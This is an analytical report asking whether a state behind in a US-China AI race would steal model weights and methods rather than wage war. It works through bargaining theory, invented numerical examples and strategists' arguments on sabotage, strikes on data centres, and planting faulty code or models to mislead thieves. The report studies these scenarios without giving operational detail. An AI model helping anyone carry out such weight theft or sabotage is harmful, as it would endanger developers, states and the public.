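# Would a state-run AI race lead to theft by hacking rather than to war?

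## What the question asks, and what could be stolen

Governments increasingly treat leadership in artificial intelligence (AI) as a matter of national security, and the United States and China are the frontrunners. If they raced each other to build the most advanced systems, one of them would at some point be behind. That state could steal the leader's technology, damage the leader's project, go to war to stop it, or buy and copy what it lacked and keep building. There is a common-sense argument that it would hack rather than fight. An AI model is a set of computer files. Copying files takes few resources, and a government can deny having done it, while a war between nuclear powers would ruin both sides.

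A state-run AI race is a competition in which governments direct, fund or control the projects that build the most advanced AI. The prize would be artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work, or superintelligence, which far exceeds them. War is a concern because some strategists think the winner could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this a "strategic monopoly" and liken a country that alone had superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. They note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and suggest that some leaders may come to think about AI in the same way. Such an attack would be preventive, meaning that it uses force now to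 stop a rival from becoming stronger later.

### Stealing, and stealing instead of fighting

Few dispute that states would steal AI technology. In *AI Security Priorities*, an agenda from the research organisation RAND, the security firm Irregular and several other bodies, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note that the 2024 US threat assessment identified AI as a priority target for foreign intelligence services. The experts they consulted also consistently described states actively targeting American AI. Some of the authors disclose that they work for firms that sell AI security, but the government's assessment does not depend on their claims.

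The disputed claim is that theft would replace war, rather than merely outnumber or accompany it. A long list of thefts cannot settle this, because states spy on each other all the time and seldom fight, so thefts would outnumber wars even if neither affected the other. Evidence for substitution would have to show that a state had reason to attack but held back because it had stolen what it needed, or expected to. Theft could also make war more likely. Spies who map a rival's data centres to copy from them also produce a list of targets, and a leader who discovers the theft may retaliate.

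Gekker and colleagues observe that the US government generally succeeds in tracing major cyber operations to their source, often to the specific group. Proof that would convince the public is harder to produce. A thief can therefore deny its guilt in public, but the victim will probably have little doubt about who did it. The victim's ignorance is therefore probably not what keeps theft from escalating.

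### What a thief could take

The most obvious target is a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. The weights may represent billions of dollars of research, but they are stored as files on computers, so hackers can in principle reach them. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that the most valuable targets are models that companies have not yet released. These are more advanced than anything on the market, and some may help automate AI research itself, so a thief could use one to build the next model.

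RAND grades the protection of model weights from security level 1 (SL1) to security level 5 (SL5), according to how strong an attacker a developer can withstand. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3, though Reuters could not verify this.

Training methods are a separate target, in which Gekker and colleagues include ways of training, innovations in model architecture and evaluation results. They think these might have strategic value beyond that of the weights. Stolen weights give a thief one model, which becomes outdated, while stolen methods help the thief train better models if it has enough compute (the chips and data centres needed to train and run AI models). Much of this material is in code, documents and staff messages, which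 hackers can read and employees can carry out of the building.

Distillation means training one model on another's answers, so that it picks up some of the other's abilities without a copy of its weights. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, described the procedure in a podcast episode on Chinese AI. A company puts millions of questions to a stronger model, records the answers and any reasoning that comes with them, and trains its own model to imitate both. This requires no break-in, because a model's answers are available to any customer. Whether it is theft is debatable, and a government could not easily treat it as comparable to raiding a laboratory.

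Hackers can steal chip designs too, but the thief would still have to manufacture the chips. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced chip-making machines, and the American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019. China is also short of the fast memory that AI chips need. According to figures from 80,000 Hours, the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. A state that lacks factories and processors can't get them by hacking. It has to buy, rent or smuggle them, or learn to make them, and this limits the value of everything else it might steal.

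The remaining target is the know-how of the people who do the work. Some of it appears in their messages, but much of it moves only when they do. So far few have moved from the United States to China. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian cites research showing that of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. She adds that Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much and have less compute for trying out new ideas. A government could still bribe or threaten people who stay, which is traditional espionage and requires no hacking.

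### From spying to general war

Hacking ranges from reading an engineer's messages to shutting down a power station. Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible moves against a rival's AI project as an escalation ladder. The table below follows their ladder, except that it lists the theft of weights and covert sabotage separately, while they put both on the same rung. The last column, which is not part of their ladder, shows whether each act serves acquisition, where the lagging state wants the technology for itself, or denial, where it wants to keep the rival from having it.

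| Act | Examples | Aim it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Spying on developers' communications, personal devices and buildings | Acquisition, and preparation for denial |
| Theft of weights | Copying a finished or unreleased model | Acquisition |
| Covert sabotage | Degrading a training run; making chips fail more often | Denial |
| Overt cyberattack | Attacking data centres or their power plants; deleting code | Denial |
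| Physical strike | Bombing data centres or their power plants | Denial |
| Wider hostilities | Attacking many data centres at once; threatening targets outside AI | Denial |

Sabotage of an AI project means covert damage by hackers or insiders. Like everything after it in the table, it gives the attacker no new technology. Theft gives the thief a copy, but the owner keeps the original and goes on improving it.

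For this reason, theft and bombing serve different goals. If a state steals the leader's best model, the two have equally good models that day. But if the leader has many times more compute, it can run more copies, train the successor sooner and open the gap again, so the thief has to keep stealing. A successful strike would slow the leader down without bringing the attacker any closer to a model of its own. A state that only wanted to catch up would have little use for a strike, but one convinced that the leader was months from permanent dominance might not be reassured by a stolen copy.

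Theft could plausibly replace an attack only where having a copy of the technology would remove the reason for attacking. Hendrycks and colleagues say a rival's superintelligence project would threaten other states because the rival might either control the system and dominate everybody or lose control of it and endanger everybody. Having a copy could ease the fear of domination. It would not reduce the danger of an accident in the rival's laboratory, and it may make an accident more likely overall, because a second state would have the same system.

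An intruder who can copy a model can often alter it too, and need not decide in advance which to do. A victim who discovers the intrusion may not know which the intruder intended, and may assume the worse of the two.

### Four possible answers

People who have thought about a lagging state's choice come down, roughly, in one of four places.

- Theft replaces war, because a state that can cheaply copy the leader's technology no longer has a reason to fight over it.
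- Theft comes first and war follows, because stealing buys time without ending the rivalry, or because its discovery starts a quarrel that gets out of hand.
- Attack comes because theft fails or is not enough, and the lagging state decides to stop the leader while it still can.
- Neither theft nor war decides the matter, because states buy, copy or build what they need.

The expectation of attack rests on what scholars of war call a commitment problem. A state that will be stronger later cannot credibly promise now not to use that strength. Stealing a model eases this problem only if it changes which state will be stronger.

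The answer that countries would buy, copy and build is easy to overlook because it also predicts peace. If China never attacked an American data centre, that would seem to support the theory that theft replaces war, when the true reason might be that Chinese firms could rent the chips they needed in Malaysia. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* calls this way of keeping up "drafting", after cyclists who ride in the leader's slipstream. Drafting includes distillation, reading about techniques that others have shown to work, and buying training data months later at a fraction of the price. The article lists the theft of weights and secrets as one more channel.

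### Who runs the race, and how far apart the runners are

By the definition above, neither country yet has a leading state-run project. In the United States, private companies own the most capable systems. Gekker and colleagues point out that the government has neither clearly committed to protecting these systems nor said what it would do if another state stole or attacked them. A foreign government might reasonably conclude that the risk of doing so is acceptable. If the same model belonged to a government programme, a thief would probably face stronger defences, and a strike would be harder to pass off as something other than an act of war. How states treat private firms is therefore an imperfect guide to how they would act in a state-run race.

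The US government has moved closer to the AI companies in recent months. In late September 2026 President Trump and six AI firms signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, with the vice president and the treasury secretary as members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). On 3 December officials met the six signatories to set deadlines. The companies are to have an internal safety team and an external auditor by the end of December 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 (CNA, 2026, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). Under these arrangements the government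 supervises the firms loosely and does not direct what they build.

China's leading models also come from companies, including large ones such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance and start-ups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu. But the government steers them. 80,000 Hours reports that when the United States approved the sale of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in January 2026, the Chinese government told its AI firms to hold off on buying it, to protect the domestic chip industry. A government that put winning an AI race above everything else would presumably have let them buy it.

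ChinaTalk reports that Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months on average, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI capabilities. 80,000 Hours puts the lag at six and a half months. ChinaTalk would add about two months to Epoch's figure, because Epoch counts from public release and American firms often keep their best models in house for longer. The lag in hacking ability looks similar. Many of the strongest open-weight models, which anybody can download, are Chinese, and Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, found in October that the best open-weight model scored about as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

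Judging by compute alone, the Chinese lag should be wider. The top American laboratories have roughly 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. A broader count gives a smaller ratio. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, uses the sixteenfold advantage to derive an expected American lead of about 13 months, and estimates that distillation cuts that lead by half.

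If each doubling of the advantage in compute is worth the same number of months, and a sixteenfold advantage (four doublings) is worth 13 months, then a fourfold advantage (two doublings) is worth six and a half. On that assumption, distillation helps Chinese firms as much as having four times as many chips would. The estimate rests on scarce evidence, mainly DeepSeek's own experiments with distillation, and other estimates vary a good deal. But if it is even roughly right, the lagging side has closed much of the gap without stealing a model's weights.

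*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-owned China Daily, put the performance gap in October at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. That is hard to reconcile with the scores on one widely used index at the end of November, when the best American model had 65 points and the best Chinese one 47, though the index had recently changed its method. The scores come from Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, which also predicts that the lag will grow to as much as nine months. Washington has tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese firms through data centres elsewhere in Asia, and American developers have made their models harder to distil. Both measures close off ways of keeping up that involve neither hacking nor force. If they remain effective, a Chinese government that wanted to stay close would have more reason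 to consider stealing the weights.

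## Bargaining theory on when a lagging state steals or attacks

Political scientists often study war as a failure of bargaining, in which something stops two states from settling a dispute they could have settled without fighting. They developed the theory with territory, armies and nuclear weapons in mind, but it applies just as well to a state that is losing an AI race. It helps show when such a state would have good reason to attack, and whether the prospect of stealing the technology would remove that reason.

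### Why states fight when a deal would be cheaper

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why states fight, since war destroys lives and wealth and both sides would have done better to agree beforehand on the settlement it produces. In his simplest example, two players must either divide $100 or fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the full $100. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each player (half of $100, less $20), and both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. Fearon calls these splits the bargaining range, which widens as fighting costs more.

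To explain a war between rational states, one therefore has to say what kept them from finding a deal in that range, or from sticking to it. Fearon thinks private information can prevent a deal when states also have a reason to lie about what they know. If both players in the example are certain of victory, each expects to gain $80 by fighting, and no division of $100 can satisfy them both. They could tell each other how strong they are, but each would gain by exaggerating, so neither would believe the other.

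In Fearon's main historical case, the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan's much better intelligence service had given its military a clear picture of Russian weaknesses in Northeast Asia before the war. The Russians thought Japan was too weak to dare attack, and refused to make real concessions. Japan couldn't correct them, because they would have dismissed an unsupported claim of strength, and explaining how it planned to win would have reduced its chances of winning.

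Spying can make peace harder to keep when only one side does it well. In 1904 only one side had good spies, and their reports pushed the two governments' expectations further apart. Something similar could happen with AI. Satellites can locate a data centre and roughly show its size, but they can't show how good an unreleased model is. A lagging state with agents inside the leading laboratory would know how good it was, while the leader might have no idea how much the agents had passed on.

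States can also fail to reach a deal when both know everything, because of the commitment problem: nobody can enforce a rising state's promise of restraint. In Fearon's model, the rising state would win a war with probability p₁ today and p₂ from tomorrow onwards, each later period counts for a fraction δ of the one before it, and war costs the declining state c. Even if the rising state hands over everything in dispute today, the declining state does better by attacking when

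δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

In bargaining theory, a lagging state attacks if it expects to lose a lot of power compared with the losses it would suffer in a war. Fearon argues that it attacks because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. He suggests that this fear made German leaders in 1914 more willing to risk war with Russia, whose army was growing, though he doubts that it caused the war by itself.

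In an AI race the lagging state is the declining one, and superintelligence would make its rival's promises even less reliable. A state that breaks a treaty today risks losing trade and allies, but a state with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore such penalties, so its earlier promises would offer little assurance. The lagging state might be content for its rival to have superintelligence if the rival shared the benefits and left it alone, but it could not enforce such a deal. One conceivable solution is an AI system built to refuse to help its own government dominate others. The lagging state would need to verify that the system worked this way, which would require access to the rival's most sensitive technology.

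Fearon also mentions that if states can transfer the sources of military power to one another, a rising state may give away some of its new strength to avoid being attacked. He sees the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too, as an example of this.

A lagging state attacks because of the power it expects to lose. Theft could also reduce that expected loss, without the leader's consent, by letting the state copy the technology that would have made its rival stronger. This is probably the best theoretical support for the claim that theft replaces war.

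### How large a shift in power it takes

When states care a great deal about the future, the cost of war has almost no effect in Fearon's formula, because a one-time cost is small relative to an endless stream of benefits. This makes the formula a poor guide to nuclear powers. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, instead assumes that war permanently destroys a share of whatever the states are fighting over. He derives a general rule that bargaining breaks down when power shifts between one period and the next by more than the two sides would save by not fighting.

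If the states are patient enough, the declining state starts a preventive war when D(1 − d) is greater than d. Here D is the amount by which the rising state's chance of winning will increase, and d is the share of the stakes that war destroys. The table shows what this rule implies.

| Share of the stakes that war destroys | Increase in the rival's chance of winning needed to make attack worthwhile |
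|---|---|
| 5% | More than 5 percentage points |
| 10% | More than 11 percentage points |
| 30% | More than 43 percentage points |
| 50% or more | No increase is large enough |

The last row matters most for the United States and China. If a war would destroy half of everything at stake, a declining state in Powell's model should accept its rival's dominance rather than fight, even if that dominance is certain. A full nuclear exchange would plausibly be that destructive. If so, fear of war would be enough to keep the peace, even if the declining state had no way to steal.

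A government considering a strike on a few data centres might expect no nuclear retaliation. It would then put the destruction at a few percent of the stakes, and even a modest shift in power would justify the attack. The choice therefore depends heavily on how likely the government thinks a limited strike is to escalate. The costs also include any trade that war would end.

The speed of the shift also matters. Powell discusses a model in which two states bargain over territory that is itself a source of military strength, so each concession weakens the state that makes it. The states still never fight as long as small concessions produce only small changes in power, because one side can keep making limited demands that the other prefers to war. War becomes possible when a small concession, such as a mountain pass, changes the balance of power abruptly.

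By analogy, steady progress in AI would leave time for bargaining and theft. The lagging state could copy each generation of models and never fall far behind. A sudden jump, perhaps because AI had begun to automate AI research, could open a large gap before concessions or theft had much effect.

Powell is also sceptical that better information leads to peace. He points out that British leaders became readier to fight in 1939 as they grew more certain of Hitler's aims, because they were unwilling to give him what he wanted. A spy's report that the leading laboratory was months from superintelligence could likewise make a lagging government readier to fight, if it did not think it could copy the system in time.

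Powell shows that a state may also prefer war when paying for deterrence year after year would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat. A state that relies on theft has similar recurring expenses, since it must break in again for every new generation of models and buy enough chips to run what it steals. In a long race, the total might make a one-time attack look more attractive than it did at the start.

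### A worked example

The example below uses numbers invented for this report to show how theft and war trade off against each other.

Suppose two states are disputing control of something, and that control is worth 1 now and 1 later. The lagging state would win a war today with probability 0.6, and victory would give it control in both periods, worth 2 in total. It would lose 0.1 from fighting whether or not it won. War is therefore worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.1 to the lagging state.

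If the lagging state stays at peace, its rival can concede at most everything today, which is worth 1. Later, the lagging state gets 0.5 if it has stolen the technology, because the two are then equals, and nothing if it has fallen behind, because its rival can then dictate terms. If s is the chance that the theft succeeds, peace is worth at most 1 + 0.5s. Attack pays only if s is below 0.2, so a one-in-four chance of stealing the technology would be enough to prevent the war.

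But if the cost of war rises from 0.1 to 0.3, war is worth only 0.9. Peace is worth at least 1 even when theft is impossible, so the lagging state never attacks. An observer who saw it steal but not attack might conclude that theft had kept the peace, when the cost of war alone was enough to deter an attack. Theft prevents war only if the cost of war is low enough that the lagging state would otherwise attack, and theft is likely enough to make peace worth more than war. The next table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

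| Assumption | The lagging state attacks if the chance of theft is |
|---|---|
| Original numbers | Below 20% |
| War costs 0.3 | Never low enough |
| Chance of winning a war is 0.7 | Below 60% |
| Stolen technology is worth 0.25 later | Below 40% |
| Stolen technology is worth 0.05 later | Anything, even 100% |
| Rival concedes only 0.8 today | Below 60% |
| Rival concedes only 0.5 today | Anything, even 100% |
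| Rival concedes only 0.5 today, and war costs 0.3 | Below 80% |

The value of the stolen technology is the weakest assumption in the original numbers. With far less compute than the United States, China might get much less than half of what was at stake from a stolen model, and theft would then need a much better chance of success to replace an attack. Late theft would also need better odds, because a copy that arrives halfway through the later period is worth about half as much, and one that arrives after the rival has gained a decisive advantage may be worth nothing.

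How much the rival concedes matters almost as much. In the example, it is rational for the rival to give up everything today to avoid a war, because it would recover it all later, but it is hard to imagine any government doing so. If the rival concedes less, the lagging state may attack even though theft is quite likely to succeed.

In this example, better security could leave the rival worse off. Under the original numbers, cutting the chance of theft from 30% to 10% would turn peace into war. If war lowered the rival's payoff by 0.1 too, fighting would be worth 0.7 to it, while it could get 0.9 by conceding just enough to satisfy the lagging state. It would do better to leave its laboratories somewhat insecure, much as Fearon's rising states gain by giving away territory. This result depends on the lagging state being close to attacking. Where the losses from war would be too great for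 it to consider attacking, better security carries no such risk.

### When the leader has reason to attack

In the example, the leader has not yet pulled ahead. Once it has, it becomes the state with something to lose, because theft could take away its advantage.

*Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe, 2012) models a state that has a powerful new weapon and a rival that has some chance of getting it in every period, through its own research or through espionage. Once both have the weapon, there is no further shift in power to fear, and they reach a settlement. Before that, the owner may attack to protect its monopoly. In the model, war is more likely when the shift in power would be large, probable and lasting. The owner has no reason to attack unless the shift would also be larger than the two sides' combined losses from war.

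Suppose that the leader would win a war with probability 0.9 while it alone has the technology and 0.5 once both states have it. Each side would lose a tenth of the stakes in every period if they fought, and each period counts for 90% as much as the one before. Under Bas and Coe's condition, the leader attacks if the lagging state's chance of stealing the technology is above about 11% per period. If each side would lose twice as much, the leader never attacks, however likely theft becomes. These numbers are also invented, and they can't be combined with those in the earlier example, which describes a different situation. Still, easier theft makes the lagging state less likely to attack but the leader more likely to.

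Bas and Coe illustrate their model with the Musket Wars in New Zealand. In the early nineteenth century, Maori tribes on the northern coast bought muskets from European traders and began raiding tribes in the south that had none. The fighting lasted almost 30 years and, by some estimates, reduced the Maori population by more than a quarter. Bas and Coe argue that the northern tribes attacked because they expected their advantage to disappear as traders reached other parts of the coast. The case matches AI only partly, because tribes with muskets could fight with few losses, and no tribe could retaliate with anything like a nuclear weapon.

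An AI leader could also make theft harder by screening laboratory staff and isolating computers, which costs far less than a war. Bas and Coe's model leaves this out because it assumes that neither state can affect the chance that the technology spreads. A leader worried about theft would almost certainly try these measures before attacking, so the model probably overstates the danger that the leader would attack. The danger of attack then shifts back to the lagging state, which loses its chance to steal.

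Theft is also less likely to provoke the leader into war if the thief lacks the chips to make much use of the stolen copy, because the leader then loses little. But the more the copy would help restore the balance between the two states, the less reason the lagging state has to attack and the more reason the leader has.

### Secrecy and mistaken wars

In another version of the model, Bas and Coe let the chance that the technology spreads increase over time. The owner then has a reason to delay attacking until the lagging state is close to success. Waiting postpones the harm of war, but the lagging state may succeed sooner than expected. Bas and Coe suggest that this is partly why the United States let the Soviet Union get the atomic bomb. The lagging state also has a reason to hide its progress, because an owner that can't tell when its rival is close to success has no obvious time to attack.

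A state that steals can hide its progress better than one that builds everything itself, because reactors and test sites are hard to conceal, while a stolen file may leave no visible trace until someone uses it. Under this model, secret theft is therefore safer for the thief than open development. In a later model by Bas and Coe, the observing state sees only part of what its rival is doing. The results include surprise acquisitions, crises over how far a programme has progressed and possibly "mistaken" preventive wars.

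A rival may also be unsure whether a programme exists. Bas and Coe's earlier paper describes a 2010 model by the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, in which a state decides whether to pursue a new weapon and its rival decides whether to attack. If the state never pursued the weapon, the rival would have no reason to attack, and the state could then gain by starting a secret programme. If the state always pursued it, the rival might always attack. In some outcomes, both therefore act unpredictably, and the rival occasionally attacks a state that has no programme.

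This kind of mistake would be easy to make with AI. If a lagging country suddenly released a much better model, the leading country might not know whether its rival had stolen the weights, distilled a model from public answers or had a good idea of its own. It would know even less about models that its rival kept secret.

The lagging state does not know s. Its hackers may have broken in before, but they can't be sure the same methods will work on the next model. The leader knows more about its own defences but less about who is attacking them. In the worked example, a lagging state that believes its chance of theft is 10% will attack, although it would have kept the peace if it had known the true figure was 30%. If it believes the chance is 30% when it is really 10%, it stays at peace and ends up with nothing.

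Even after a successful theft, a lagging state may be unsure what it has. Bas and Coe point out that if the Americans had known about Soviet atomic spying, they could have fed the spies false information and slowed the Soviet programme. An AI laboratory could do the same by planting faulty code or a sabotaged model. The thief would have to test what it had taken before relying on it for its security.

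Both states might attack even earlier, before anyone has the technology. Bas and Coe cite the Six-Day War of 1967. According to some recent historians, Israel feared that Egypt was about to attack its nuclear programme and struck first. Other historians dispute this, and Bas and Coe do not try to settle the question. In their theory, such wars require both sides to know what the next technology is and how much it will change the balance. Most new technologies have modest effects, so states that are unsure what is coming have little reason to fight over it.

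This counts against an early war over superintelligence, since governments have no example of it to observe and experts disagree about what it would do. This obstacle to war may not last, because governments will get a better idea of how much military power AI systems confer as the systems improve. A lagging state could then become convinced of the danger while it is still strong enough to act, but it would still have to judge when to do so. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* warns that it will be very hard to know when a rival's AI has reached the critical point, and that this could leave both sides ready to attack on ambiguous evidence.

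These models show what could lead rational states to war, but none can predict a particular war. *War Is in the Error Term*, a response to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why one dispute ended in war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Powell adds that leaders may have different interests from the state. A ruling faction may choose war because victory would help it stay in power, even if the country would do better by accepting a deal.

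### Whether easy theft slows the race or tightens it

Theft could also affect the risk of conflict indirectly, by changing how hard states race. The RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a series of games. The simplest is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, although both would gain by cooperating. Cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but the two countries end up sabotaging each other. Adding "wonder weapons", the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, or repeated play makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds shared dangers, such as AI that escapes its makers' control or spreads to others.

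Sabotage aims to deny the leader the technology, so these games give little support to the idea that a lagging state would be content to steal a copy, though they don't show that it would go to war either. Their weight as evidence depends on the payoffs Root assigns to each outcome, and nobody has good evidence for what those payoffs should be.

Better protection of model weights would arguably make the race more intense. If a rival can easily steal the winner's model, the winner will not stay ahead for long. Winning is then worth less and losing is less frightening, so both states have less reason to hurry. Suppose a government expects a 12-month lead but believes there is an even chance that its rival will steal the model after two months. Its expected lead falls to seven months, and it may be less willing to spend heavily or take risks to get it. A lagging state that expects to steal the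 result may also spend less on its own research.

The usual reply is that theft narrows the gap, and a leader with a rival close behind can't slow down for safety tests without risking its lead. The argument that theft weakens the race by making winning less valuable also assumes that a lead matters only if it lasts. If a few weeks with superintelligence were enough to gain a decisive advantage, a theft two months later would come too late to make winning less valuable. Both states would race just as hard as before, and the thief would be closer to winning.

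In the preliminary draft *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) examine when a close race is more dangerous. In their model, two states compete to use a new technology first, and each can see how much the other knows about it. In every period, a state can wait and learn more, use a cautious version, or use the most powerful version it can build. A more powerful version improves a state's chance of winning but raises the risk of a catastrophe for both sides, such as an accidental nuclear war. The winner scores 0 and the loser scores −e, but both score −1 if there is a catastrophe. The number e, between 0 and 1, measures how hostile the two states are, or how bad each thinks it would be for the other to win.

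They find that the race can become either safer or more dangerous when the lagging state catches up. If hostility is moderate, or the lagging state is so far behind that taking risks would hardly help, it avoids them. Catching up then gives it a real chance of winning, so it starts to take risks and the danger to both states increases. If the two states are very hostile and the lagging state is fairly capable, it is already cutting corners because it sees no other way to win. In that case, catching up makes it more careful, and the danger falls.

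On this account, theft would reduce the danger in the kind of race people worry about most, between bitter rivals who are not far apart. But the result is about research and applies only partly to theft. In the model, a state catches up by learning more about the technology, and so also learns to use it safely. A state that steals an AI system's weights gets the capability without the builders' experience. The model's risk of disaster depends on how far the power of the system a state uses exceeds its understanding of the technology, and stealing weights would widen that gap.

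Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can increase the total danger, because states become willing to use more powerful versions of it. In one of their low-hostility examples, one state starts ahead, and both states always use the most powerful version if its risk of disaster is below about 17%. If the risk is above about 20%, both hold off while one is ahead, and use only a cautious version if the other draws level. An improvement that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore lead both to take risks they had previously avoided.

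Their results apply only where both states would rather lose the race than suffer the disaster. A government that considered its rival's victory as bad as a nuclear war would fall outside the model and would have little reason to be cautious, whether it was ahead, behind or level.

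## Strategists' arguments about sabotage and strikes in an AI race

Some strategists who have applied this kind of reasoning to AI expect a close race to lead to the use of force. They assume a lagging state would spy, and probably steal. But they doubt this would be enough to protect it from a rival on the verge of superintelligence, so they think it would also consider sabotaging or bombing the rival's project. Their critics reply that nuclear weapons would still protect a country that had lost the race, so it would have much less reason to attack.

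### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In the best-known version of the argument, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say that a rival's superintelligence would endanger other states whether or not the rival kept control of it, so those states have reason to threaten to sabotage the project. If all the leading states can carry out this threat, none can expect to complete a bid for dominance, and there is little point in starting one. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. They think the world is already approaching MAIM.

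A lagging state would carry out the threat by climbing the escalation ladder described earlier, from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and missiles. If the theory is right, the later steps never happen, because each government holds back, knowing that the other could take them. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that governments make their escalation ladders clear to one another and build large data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people.

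The comparison with nuclear weapons is weak in two ways. A country whose missiles can survive an attack loses little by waiting until it is sure the attack is real. Under MAIM, a country that waits for certainty may find its rival's system finished and impossible to stop, so it has to act on incomplete evidence. The penalty is also much lighter than destruction in a nuclear war. A state that loses a data centre can build another, and may think the prize is worth several attempts. Its rivals would have to sabotage every attempt, each time risking a wider conflict.

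### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach a similar conclusion by starting from the assumptions of American advocates of a race. These advocates assume that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand the stakes. Katzke and Futerman ask what would follow if these assumptions were true, without defending them.

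Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would give a state a decisive advantage only if military capability rose suddenly, since a gradual rise would give other states time to keep up or intervene. Superintelligence would also have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. But if American leaders believe it will do this, Chinese leaders can believe it too. An American project would then threaten China's survival, and China could rationally attack the data centres and chip factories behind it. Some Americans have given China reason to worry. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wants a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

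China would not want a nuclear war either, so it would look for an attack it thought it could keep limited. It might use hackers, conventional weapons or, at the extreme, tactical nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman point out that non-nuclear options may make an attack more likely, because the attacker would expect a milder response.

They see only three ways a state could race without a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not realise how important superintelligence is, which contradicts the assumption that governments understand the stakes. It might keep the project secret, which is probably impossible at the scale required. Or its rivals might believe they could still win.

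Theft could help bring about this last situation. A lagging state that could steal each new model would have reason to think it was still in the race, and might put off attacking. But it would need to be confident that it could steal the decisive model before its rival could use it. Katzke and Futerman mention espionage alongside military intervention as another response to the same threat.

Their argument assumes that superintelligence would defeat nuclear deterrence. Somebody who doubts this can reject the conclusion, but also loses the main reason for racing. The argument is therefore the biggest problem for people who want the United States to race for dominance and expect China to do nothing about it.

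### What state control changes

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. If the government took over the work, a lagging state would have different options.

A rival state would find it harder to steal from a state-run project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND report which found that it may be impossible to stop well-resourced states from stealing model weights without government assistance. A state project would have that help from the start, including counter-intelligence officers and strict vetting of staff.

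A centralised project might be easier to bomb because it could have fewer sites, but private firms are already putting huge numbers of chips in one place. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* describes an 11-gigawatt site in Texas, a 7.2-gigawatt facility in Montana and a proposed campus in Utah covering 40,000 acres (about 160 square kilometres). The Utah campus would have its own gas pipeline and a nine-gigawatt power station. Nobody could hide a site of that size, and an attacker might be able to shut it down by cutting off its gas. A government could make its project harder to bomb than a private one by spreading the chips over several sites and putting air defences around them.

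State control would also make the project look more threatening. A company that trains a large model can plausibly claim that it wants to sell the model, but a rival government would find it hard to believe that a secret programme modelled on the Manhattan Project had such a harmless aim.

State control probably makes a lagging state less likely to steal and more likely to use force. In the worked example on bargaining, cutting the chance of theft led to war only when the lagging state was already close to attacking. A state-run project might both bring the lagging state close to attacking and cut its chance of theft. The main counterargument is that an attack on a government facility would be more clearly an act of war, so the attacker would have to expect a harsher response.

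### Planning for an American laggard

In most of these arguments, China is the lagging state. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), which Jacob Stokes wrote for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, also considers what the United States should do if China were ahead. Stokes worked on national security in the Obama administration.

Stokes's recommendations in the report's summary are more cautious than the headlines, which made the report sound like a call to bomb China. He doesn't mention strikes in them. He wants the government to run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. He also recommends talks with China about AI and better ways of tracking how close each country is to AGI.

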